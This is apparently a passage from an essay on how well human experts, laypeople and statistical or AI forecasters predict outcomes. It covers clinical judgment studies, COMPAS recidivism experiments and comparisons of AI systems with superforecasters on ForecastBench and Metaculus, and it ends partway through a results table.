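Knowing more about a subject can make people less willing to defer to a statistical rule. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball got fewer right than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by applying it every time. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried this kind of statistical help in only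 a few settings.

### The case for the clinicians

From 1958 onward, the psychologist Robert Holt argued that comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas were lopsided. In *Clinical and Statistical Prediction*, published that year, he complained that researchers compared statistics at its best with clinicians at their most naive. Before making predictions, statisticians studied the outcome, selected useful predictors and checked the formula on new cases. Clinicians often had to use material they hadn't chosen to predict an outcome they had never studied. Holt wanted researchers to give clinicians the same preparation.

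Holt was right about the difference in preparation. Grove and Meehl found that experience hardly matters, but that only partly answers Holt, because clinicians can practise for twenty years without learning how most of their predictions turned out, and Holt had a different kind of preparation in mind. The 4,000 practice judgments are a better answer, but they cover only one task. Holt's complaint therefore still applies to what clinicians could do if they were systematically told the outcomes, though it is less relevant to a hospital that will never tell them.

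He also doubted that prediction is an important part of what clinicians do. In *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004), the psychologists Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger argued that the research often tested clinicians on tasks outside their expertise. A therapist may understand a patient well without having any special insight into the patient's future grades.

Dawes replied to Holt that understanding someone should bring at least some ability to predict what they will do. Grove and Meehl add that a clinician who chooses a treatment is already predicting that it will work better than the alternatives. Those replies seem right for diagnosis, violence, suicide risk and response to treatment, which clinicians have to predict. They don't apply to the decisions a therapist makes from one minute to the next, such as whether to stay silent or ask a question. Grove and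 Meehl knew of no formula that had been tried on those decisions, so neither clinicians nor formulas have been shown to be better at them.

Critics also complain that clinicians in many studies didn't get to interview the patients. Goldberg's psychologists, for example, never met a patient. But the lack of interviews can't explain the overall record, because clinicians usually had more information than the formula and still lost or tied.

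A few medical studies suggest that seeing the patient can make predictions much more accurate. In an intensive care unit, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a formula called APACHE-II. The doctor may have noticed something that the formula's inputs left out. If so, the result shows that examining patients helps, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor or the formula combines evidence better. Dawes and colleagues suggest adding the doctor's observations to the formula, and they note that its successor, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting which patients would leave the hospital alive.

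Westen and Weinberger's remaining objection is the strongest. They distinguish who observes the patient from how the observations are combined. Clinicians may be excellent observers whose knowledge is lost when researchers ask for a single overall opinion. If clinicians instead rated a structured set of descriptions, a formula could use their observations. Meehl could have accepted all of this, because his claim was only about how to combine observations.

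Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of 193 patients who died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, supports the distinction. Pathologists examined slides of each patient's tissue, rated nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the nine feature ratings did predict survival modestly, which shows that the pathologists had noticed useful information that their overall ratings didn't reflect.

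The pathologists may also have had a different elicitation problem. Einhorn fitted his formula to survival time, but the pathologists rated severity, which should be related to survival but isn't the same thing. A pathologist who could have estimated a patient's remaining months might still have used "severe" to mean something else. So the study is good evidence that the ratings contained useful information, but weaker evidence that the pathologists couldn't have combined it themselves.

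Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. If that is right, asking an expert for one overall prediction relies on their weaker skill. The best way to elicit a clinician's knowledge may be to ask for ratings of each factor and combine them with a formula. It is then hard to classify the result as a win for either "the clinician" or "the formula", because the winning formula depends on the clinician's ratings.

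### Where the psychologists lost accuracy

Goldberg's equations, each built to imitate one psychologist, help to separate poor observation, poor weighting and inconsistency. He built them without using the true diagnoses, so they contained no information about psychosis that the psychologists lacked. Yet 25 of the 29 equations predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the equations from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

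Goldberg explains this with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G is the correlation between that sum and the weighted sum that best imitates the judge, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. Rₛ is how closely the judge's ratings follow the imitation. The last term covers accurate judgment that no weighted sum captures, such as recognizing a telling pattern, and C measures how well that part of the judge's ratings matches the corresponding part of the diagnoses. Goldberg's averages for the 29 psychologists were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Putting them in one at a time shows where the accuracy went:

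| Prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Best weighted sum of the scores | 0.46 |
| A typical psychologist's weights, always applied in the same way | 0.31 |
| The same weights, applied as closely as the psychologist followed them | 0.24 |
| With accurate judgment outside the weighted sum added | 0.28 |

People often cite this study to show that clinicians lose because they are inconsistent. Inconsistency explains why the imitations won, but the larger loss came earlier. The psychologists' weights cost them 0.15. Departing from those weights cost 0.07, and they recovered about 0.05 of this, probably by noticing patterns that the weighted sum missed. (With rounded averages the last two steps add up to slightly more than 0.28.)

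These two losses need different remedies. Averaging several ratings would remove much of the inconsistency without giving clinicians any new knowledge, so the inconsistency is an elicitation gap. The wrong weights look more like missing knowledge, since a psychologist who misunderstands which scores indicate psychosis will use the wrong weights however clear the instructions are. Better training might correct the weights, but the 4,000 practice judgments did not.

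According to Dawes and colleagues, studies consistently find that the part of a judgment the weighted sum doesn't capture is unrelated to accuracy. Goldberg's results are slightly more favorable to the psychologists. C, which measures this relationship, was never large, but it was positive in every group of patients except the smallest.

When psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of graduate students, every judge's imitation was also more accurate than the judge. Robert Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which companies would go bankrupt, and in his analysis 77% of them did better than their imitations. But Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the imitations did better than the officers. The imitations had been the poorly elicited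 side in Libby's analysis, because their data was in an unsuitable form.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but we then learn that the professor recently broke a leg and is immobilized in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula. Its designers had no reason to include something as rare as a broken leg, but many other rare facts could matter too, and together they might affect a sizable share of cases.

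Clinicians often appeal to this example when they overrule a formula. Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula both give yes-or-no predictions and disagree in a share d of the cases. In each of those cases exactly one of them is right. If the clinician is right in a share q of them, then

clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × [q − (1 − q)] = d × (2q − 1)

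A clinician beats the formula only by being right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Clinicians in the 136 studies rarely beat it, so they can't usually have been right when they disagreed with it. In Leli and Filskov's study, the experienced clinicians finished 8 percentage points behind the formula even after seeing its answer. If they disagreed with it in 20% of cases, they were right in only 30% of those.

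This argument is weak because it treats all disagreements alike. Clinicians also depart from a formula when they have seen no broken leg but weigh the evidence badly or inconsistently. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree in 100 cases. In 10 of them, the clinician has spotted a real broken leg and is right 9 times. In the other 90, the clinician has misjudged the evidence and is right 30 times. The clinician is right in 39 of the 100 cases and the formula in 61. Someone who overruled the formula only for the broken legs would be right in 69.

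Grove and Meehl accept that clinicians may decide well when they overrule a formula for a special reason, and warn that telling them to stop could then make matters worse. They suggest teaching clinicians that the formula usually does better and that they should overrule it only for a very clear reason. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined whether overruling a formula for special reasons leads to good decisions. In the usual experiments, clinicians see a formula's answer and may use it as they like, so the results don't separate special reasons from differences of opinion.

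The example is also persuasive largely because it is so clear. Nobody disputes whether a person is in a hip cast, or how the cast would affect plans for an evening out. But a parole officer who thinks a prisoner's new girlfriend will keep him out of trouble has to guess how much she influences him and how that influence will affect his chance of committing another crime.

Robyn Dawes tested how often such exceptions turn up in graduate admissions. As Dawes and colleagues recount, the Oregon psychology department had decided to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. Dawes told the other committee members that they would see only applicants above it, but secretly passed along anyone below it who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a real chance of admission.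 For every applicant below the cutoff with an unusual strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. Doctors may find real exceptions more often, since an examination can reveal something obvious, such as a broken leg, that no one thought to include in the formula.

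## Can a change in how people are asked reverse the result?

Practice with feedback barely helped the judges who competed with Goldberg's rule. In an experiment on predicting crime, similar practice improved predictions by 2 percentage points for one outcome and 23 for a rarer one. That experiment was part of a dispute over whether untrained people can predict reoffending as well as a program that American courts use.

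### A near-tie with the courts' software

The program COMPAS estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), it had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared it with 400 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

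Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The participant then predicted, yes or no, whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. Everyone got $1, and anyone who was right more than 65% of the time got another $5.

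On average, the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS is no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of prior convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137 features. They wrote that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction", as quoted in Bansak (2018), *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*.

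That last conclusion goes too far. The formula that uses two facts is also an algorithm, so its success casts doubt on whether COMPAS needs 137 features, but not on formulas in general.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the study had given laypeople an "edge". The descriptions contained almost only facts that predict reoffending, while real officials have to work through a lot of irrelevant material. The feedback also trained the participants, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they release. Holsinger and colleagues expected the predictions to be much less accurate without feedback.

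They also compared the feedback to overfitting, in which a formula learns chance patterns in the cases used to build it and so does worse on new ones. This comparison seems wrong, because participants judged each defendant before learning the outcome, so feedback could help only with new cases. Feedback gave participants an advantage over judges but not over the formula, since researchers usually build such formulas from thousands of past outcomes and participants saw at most 50.

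### The replication

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 new participants from Mechanical Turk, who made 32,250 predictions in total. They changed several conditions:

- They assigned participants at random to get feedback after every answer or none at all.
- They used four datasets with different base rates. Two covered the same 1,000 Broward County defendants as the first study, but one asked about any rearrest (48% of defendants) and the other about rearrest for a violent crime (11%). The other two came from places that used a different risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), and had base rates of 29% and 9%.
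- In the two LSI-R datasets, they also varied the amount of information at random. Some participants saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests. Others read a sentence about each of ten risk factors, such as drug use, work and criminal history.
- They asked everyone for a probability instead of a yes or no. Participants chose one of six ranges and then one of five percentages within it, which made a 30-point scale. The scale left out 50%, so the researchers could convert every answer into a yes or a no.

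Participants again earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $5, but the bonus now depended on their Brier score. The researchers also repeatedly told them the base rate.

The new answer format matters because a yes or no can hide how likely a person thinks an outcome is. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that laypeople often predict a rearrest even when they put its chance well below 50%. Perhaps they think missing a future offender is worse than wrongly predicting a rearrest.

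The yes-or-no format also weakens a criticism that Bansak made after reanalyzing the 2018 data. Bansak treated the share of the 20 participants who said yes about a defendant as the group's probability. The resulting probabilities were overconfident and less reliable than those of two statistical models. But no participant had given a probability. If all 20 people think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 may say yes, which makes the share 100%. The analysis shows that vote shares make poor probabilities, but the participants may not have been overconfident.

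Lin and colleagues' results for the Broward County defendants were:

| Outcome to predict | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Always answering "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent rearrest (11% of defendants) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

(The figures with feedback count only each person's last ten answers, when they had already had 40 rounds of practice.)

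On the original question, removing feedback lowered people's scores by only 2 points, to 62%, the same as Dressel and Farid's participants had scored with feedback. So feedback can't be the main reason for the near-tie in 2018, although critics often cite it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), for example, in *Man and Machine*, call the participants' good performance a likely artefact of the study's design and point to the feedback. A better explanation is that nearly half of the defendants reoffended and a few simple facts were enough to predict who would. Someone who predicted reoffending about half the time was therefore close to the actual rate, even without practice.

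For violent rearrest, people trailed COMPAS by 29 points without feedback and by 6 with it, so the elicitation gap without feedback was at least 23 points. But feedback never put people clearly ahead of the machines. In the three datasets that Lin and colleagues added, people scored below both the existing tool and a new statistical formula, with or without feedback.

### How good is 89%?

COMPAS was 89% accurate, compared with 60%, but answering "no" every time would do just as well because only about 110 of every 1,000 defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. Slobogin (2026) points out in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that always answering "no" is often the most accurate approach when violence is rare, but is useless to a court that wants to identify the most dangerous people.

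Some arithmetic shows what people without feedback were doing wrong. At 60% accuracy, they were wrong about 400 of every 1,000 defendants. Suppose they missed m of the 110 who were rearrested for violence. The rest of their errors were then 400 − m false alarms, and they correctly said yes to 110 − m people, so that

number of yes answers = (400 − m) + (110 − m) = 510 − 2m

Since m lies between 0 and 110, they said yes to between 290 and 510 people. They therefore predicted violence at least two and a half times as often as it occurred, even though the researchers had told them the base rate. With feedback, they were wrong about 170 people, and the same calculation gives between 60 and 280 yes answers. Lin and colleagues also directly observed that people who got feedback gradually became less likely to predict a rearrest.

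Feedback therefore taught people to say yes less often, but it may not have made them better at telling dangerous defendants from harmless ones. Accuracy can't separate these two effects when the outcome is rare. In the factory, a reviewer who forecast 30 points too high on every report got 66 reports right instead of 80, but ranked them equally well.

Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well participants ranked defendants by risk. Participants and a new formula did about equally well when both had only the few basic facts. When both got the ten risk factors, the formula improved but participants hardly did. In the dataset where 9% of defendants went back to prison, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who did, compared with 74% for the LSI-R, 80% for the new formula and 50% expected from choosing at random. In the dataset with a 29% base rate, the figures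 were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the formula.

These results are better evidence for the machines than the 89% is, but they cover only people without feedback. People given feedback kept shifting their forecasts up or down, which makes early and late forecasts hard to rank together, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice would improve their ranking. The two sides were also unequally prepared, which was Holt's old complaint about clinicians. For each person in the 9% dataset, the new formula had learned from the outcomes of the other 1,953, while the participants had learned from none.

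Slobogin says the ranking results show that people barely beat chance when the information is "noisier", and concludes that judges probably do badly in courtrooms full of irrelevant detail. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it, because all ten added risk factors were relevant. Those factors helped people little, but didn't make their predictions noticeably worse.

### Too much help, or too little?

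The two studies could be read as showing that Dressel and Farid elicited people's judgment better than courts do, in which case their participants' score would overstate how well judges predict. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Dressel and Farid reply that judges and parole officers have years of experience that online workers lack, so the feedback in the experiment made up for only some of the difference.

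This reply is weak if judges' experience doesn't include outcomes. Their experience might even mislead them. A judge may see some reoffenders back in court but hear nothing about the people who didn't reoffend, and could easily overestimate how common reoffending is.

The other reading is that Lin and colleagues withheld practice answers, which are cheap to provide, from half of their participants. Forty of these answers were enough to bring people to 83% accuracy in predicting violent rearrest, and the participants earned only about $25 an hour. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could require judges to record their risk estimates and later tell them how many of the people they considered high-risk had reoffended. Waiting for those outcomes might take years, but judges could also practise on old cases, as the participants did. A court could also correct judges' estimates afterwards without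 training the judges. For example, if only 11% of the people to whom judges give a 40% chance of reoffending go on to reoffend, a clerk can replace 40% with 11%.

Both readings are reasonable. The 60% is a better guide to how accurately judges predict when their court never tells them the outcomes, while the 83% is a better guide to how accurate people can learn to be. Neither percentage measures how well people identify the most dangerous defendants, an ability Lin and colleagues expect to be harder to improve than accuracy.

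The machine side had room for improvement too. Lin and colleagues used data on 6,214 other Broward County defendants to build a simple formula that predicted any rearrest correctly 68% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models (2024)* tested language models that are now old on COMPAS data. On their own, they did no better than people or COMPAS, but they improved when the prompt included COMPAS scores or people's answers, and sometimes they then beat people. That improvement may partly come from copying, because a model that sees the COMPAS score is like the clinicians in Leli and Filskov's study who saw the rule's answer.

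None of the participants in these experiments were recruited as judges, and real judges are hard to study. Researchers see whom a judge releases but not what the judge predicted, and they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of such studies as mixed. In a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, which suggests that they ranked high-risk defendants poorly. But a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, made more errors than judges did and was needlessly harsh. A third study found that some of its 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Online workers' scores are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about judges, who might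 do better or worse.

### When participants can't work out the best answer

The participants without feedback did badly on violent rearrest, but that may not mean their judgment was poor. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can call decisions biased or flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best answer. To check this, they imagine a perfectly rational participant who fully understands the instructions. If that participant couldn't identify the best answer, an ordinary person's failure to give it isn't evidence of poor judgment.

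The best answer here is the best one given the available information, which may turn out to be wrong. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has made a good decision even if the day stays dry. To make the best answer identifiable, researchers have to tell participants:

- which outcomes are possible and which answers they can give;
- how the researchers will score each answer;
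- how common each outcome is and how the clues relate to it, unless the clues already give the probability directly.

Researchers should also score answers with the rule they gave participants, unless they asked for probabilities and used a rule that rewards honest ones, such as the Brier score. In that case, they can apply other rules to the same answers.

One of Hullman and colleagues' examples shows why the scoring rule matters. People decide whether to book a flight that might be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 points if the flight is on time and loses 1 point if it is late. Not booking loses 0.5 points if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. If the chance of a delay is p, the expected scores are

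booking: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p

not booking: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

Booking is better only if p is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. Someone who turns down a flight with a 40% chance of delay has made the right choice, although the flight will probably be on time. If researchers score people only on whether they turned down late flights and booked punctual ones, they will record many good decisions as mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues' participants may have been in a similar position if they considered a missed offender worse than a false alarm.

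Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI, published between 2018 and 2021. The standard was relevant to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 clearly met it at least in part, 7 by giving participants enough information in every condition and 3 by doing so in some conditions. Another 25 did not give enough information, and 4 reported too little to tell. Only 7 of the 39 evaluated answers with the same scoring rule they had used to reward participants.

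The sample covers people working with AI rather than competing against it, so it doesn't show how many contests between people and machines have the same flaw. The standard also applies to only some conclusions. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomized experiment can show that people did better in one condition than in another, even if nobody could have known the best answer. A judge's job may also include knowing things that no instructions supply, so an employer who wants to know which side predicts better can count a lack of knowledge against people, as long as nobody describes it as poor reasoning.

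When participants have enough information, researchers can look for the source of their errors. They may start with the wrong base rate, misread the evidence, combine the two incorrectly, or choose an answer that doesn't follow from what they believe. They may also have misunderstood the task.

By this standard, the participants without feedback in Lin and colleagues' study made one clear mistake about violent rearrest. They knew the base rate was 11%, and the scale included 12%. Answering 12% every time would have made them right about 89% of the defendants, with a Brier score of about 0.10, but their accuracy was only 60%. Either they didn't use the base rate properly or they misunderstood what it meant. But nobody had told them how strongly age, past arrests or the current charge predicts violence, so their mistakes in ranking defendants may reflect a lack of knowledge that the formula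 had gained from thousands of past cases.

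## Have AI forecasters really caught up with the best human forecasters?

By December 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with small groups of elite human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. The strongest evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where professionals and AI systems have predicted the same events in the same weeks. A more famous claim comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares each new AI system with superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024. The dispute over that claim is largely about elicitation, meaning whether the superforecasters and the AI systems each worked under conditions that showed their skill.

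### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench releases 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series. These include whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms. These include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a chance of about 36%.

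For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions, drawn at random from a set of 200. For roughly the first half, everyone forecast alone. After that, participants could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and add forecasts on questions outside their own 20. Each question received at least three forecasts, and about eight on average. The median of these is the superforecasters' official answer.

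The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. They had one hour to answer 20 questions and write down their reasons, or three minutes per question. By October 2025, many models ranked above the public, but that shows little about how well ordinary people could forecast with more time.

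New AI systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, and the new questions may be harder or easier. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions it subtracts the market's own squared error:

adjusted score = average of [(f − o)² − (m − o)²]

Here f is the forecast, m is the market price on the day forecasts were due, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) applied this rule to the superforecasters' 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score was about −0.017.

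Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from other forecasters' scores. Suppose that in 2024 the superforecasters scored 0.10 and an old model scored 0.14 on the same questions. In 2026 the old model scores 0.18 on new questions, and a new model scores 0.13. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.04 and the new model beat it by 0.05, so the new model is rated 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although they never saw the 2026 questions.

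This works only if the old model is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. A model that has no information from after its training may get worse as the world changes, which would make the new model look better than it is. According to Dominus, the institute excludes models from its difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since their training data ended. That reduces the problem, but the comparison then has to go through several models in turn, and each step adds some uncertainty.

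### The claim of parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger projected in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that AI would catch up around November 2026. AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

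The institute tested the hypothesis that each system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference. But a test on a small or noisy sample can easily miss a real difference, and p-values around 0.15 would be unsurprising if the superforecasters and those systems differed slightly.

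The institute acknowledged that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical link to them gets less reliable over time, and that rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also thought the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

Repeated attempts also favour the AI side. In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster pointed out that some AI system will eventually pass the human mark by luck if enough of them try. Suppose ten systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a one-in-six chance of ranking above them. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one ranks above them is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. Luck is a less convincing explanation when 17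 submissions rank above the superforecasters, although the submissions share some of their luck because they answer many of the same questions.

### Did the superforecasters get a fair chance?

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up. Its reply to the institute, *Not So Fast*, describes the benchmark's human forecasts as a frozen snapshot, made by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. It says superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and that the benchmark leaves most of this out.

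The superforecasters spent about half of the nine days in a group stage, so "largely alone" is only partly right. The benchmark also scores their median, which gives them much of the benefit of pooling. It is unclear how well they used the group stage, since they may have had little time for a question they had just joined. A question with only three forecasts also gains less from a median than one with eight.

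ForecastBench scores one forecast per question and date, made by a single deadline, for both people and AI systems, so neither can revise their answers when later news arrives. This doesn't obviously favour either side, and the results don't show who would gain more from updating. Superforecasters might gain more than AI systems, but a company can rerun an AI system every hour at little cost, while a person has to find the time.

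Good Judgment also cites the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments, in which teams did better than individuals. In Satopää and colleagues' data, training improved Brier scores by 0.02 and teamwork by another 0.05, while simple averaging improved untrained people's scores by about 0.05. Bastani and colleagues estimate that AI improves on ForecastBench by about 0.016 a year, so the gain from teamwork equals about three years of AI progress.

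Subtracting 0.05 from the superforecasters' score would be a mistake, though, because the remaining human elicitation gap is probably much smaller. The volunteers in those experiments were mostly ordinary forecasters, who have more inconsistency to remove than superforecasters do. The gains from teamwork and pooling also overlap, because both even out individual errors, and the 2024 superforecasters had some of both. But the differences between AI and superforecaster scores are small too. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.022 in August 2026 and the superforecasters' was −0.017, so an improvement of 0.005, a tenth of the original team effect, would erase Cassi's lead.

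The "frozen" part of the objection applies more to the questions than to the superforecasters, whose ability is unlikely to have changed much in two years. (They could now use AI models, but that would test a different kind of judge.) Dominus checked one way the difference in questions could distort the market scores. Forecasters generally find it easier to improve on a market price when the market is uncertain, so a set with many uncertain questions could make whoever answers it look better. Correcting for the mix of questions improved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. Chance matters much more, because with only 57 resolved questions, the 95% interval for their adjusted score runs from −0.035 to −0.002.

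Good Judgment's complaint about the content of the questions is harder to answer. It points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data, which AI systems do quickly and thoroughly. Their skill is real, but a foreign ministry that wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold should be wary of a score that depends so much on temperatures, sports and share prices.

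### Did the AI systems get a fair chance?

The opposite complaint is that early comparisons gave people advantages that the models lacked. Karger and colleagues mention a finding that GPT-4, asked for a forecast without any help, was much less accurate than the combined forecasts of a crowd. Only the human forecasts were pooled. When another team pooled forecasts from 12 models in 2024, the result rivalled the human crowd's, though the test covered few questions.

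For a long time, the institute also ran most of its own models on ForecastBench with a basic prompt and no recent news, because it wanted to track the models rather than the tools around them. Superforecasters could search the web, and they gave the institute their search terms and the pages they used. Bastani and colleagues said in October 2025 that their results probably underestimated what the models could do.

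The evidence from 2024 doesn't entirely support this complaint. Karger and colleagues gave models news articles, but this didn't improve the models' forecasts. They also pooled nine forecasts from three models, but the pool didn't reach the top ten.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the news result. It describes a forecasting system with an elaborate scaffold, built at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. In the older search method, a model writes a few queries at the start and has to use whatever comes back. With the new system's adaptive search, the model reads the results and then chooses what to look for next. On ForecastBench questions, a model scored 0.123 without search, 0.122 or 0.117 with the older method, depending on the search provider, and 0.118 or 0.114 with adaptive search. Researchers using a weak search tool could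 therefore easily conclude that search doesn't help.

The full system, the AIA Forecaster, works in three steps:

1. Several copies of a model research the question independently, and each gives a probability.
2. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the copies and runs more searches to settle them.
3. A statistical correction moves the final probability away from 50%, because models tend to be too cautious.

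Alur and colleagues found that forecasts from single runs were unstable and that averaging them was hard to beat. When they asked a supervisor model to read all the forecasts and choose a final one, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor helped only when they asked it to check facts.

On the same questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, a statistical tie. (The superforecasters' score was given earlier as 0.096 because Karger and colleagues weighted the two types of question equally, while Alur and colleagues averaged over all the forecasts, most of which were on dataset questions.) OpenAI's o3, without the AIA Forecaster's scaffold, scored 0.122. The AIA Forecaster therefore beat o3 by about 0.014, close to the whole gap between superforecasters and the best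 AI systems in late 2025.

This comparison avoids the problem of different questions, but later information may have leaked into the AI forecasts. Alur and colleagues ran their system after many of the events had happened and tried to hide everything published after the forecasting date. They estimate that 1.65% of search results still revealed later information. The share of forecasts affected could be higher, because a forecast can draw on many search results. They also ran a smaller test on live markets, where no such leak is possible, and describe their system as highly competitive with the market there.

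The correction in the third step was also applied only to the AI forecasts. Nobody moved the superforecasters' median away from 50%, though medians and averages of human forecasts are often too cautious as well. The choice of median or mean can also affect the score. On these questions, the general public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159. For superforecasters, the two scores differed by only about 0.001, so they may have had less to gain from better pooling.

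A simple scaffold can work well. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, xAI gave its model web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight of its forecasts. In January 2026, this method tied for second place with Cassi's much longer pipeline, 0.017 behind the superforecasters.

Metaculus runs its own bots, which use different models with one fixed prompt. Comparing them with the rest of the field shows how much the other bots gain from scaffolds. The best of these simple bots came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Between those dates, Metaculus surveyed bot makers and concluded that the choice of scaffold matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. Longer reasoning also helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared. Against the other simple bots, for example, GPT-5.1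 scored 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 with less.

### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters, called Pros, who have excellent records on the platform. In spring 2026, the Pros had three days to forecast each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on other questions, so no bot was picked because it got lucky on the questions that counted.

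For yes-or-no questions, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots score about −20 for giving it 57% and about −1.4 for giving it 69%. The team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, or an average for questions about quantities.

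Metaculus published the results up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, added the summer contest:

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
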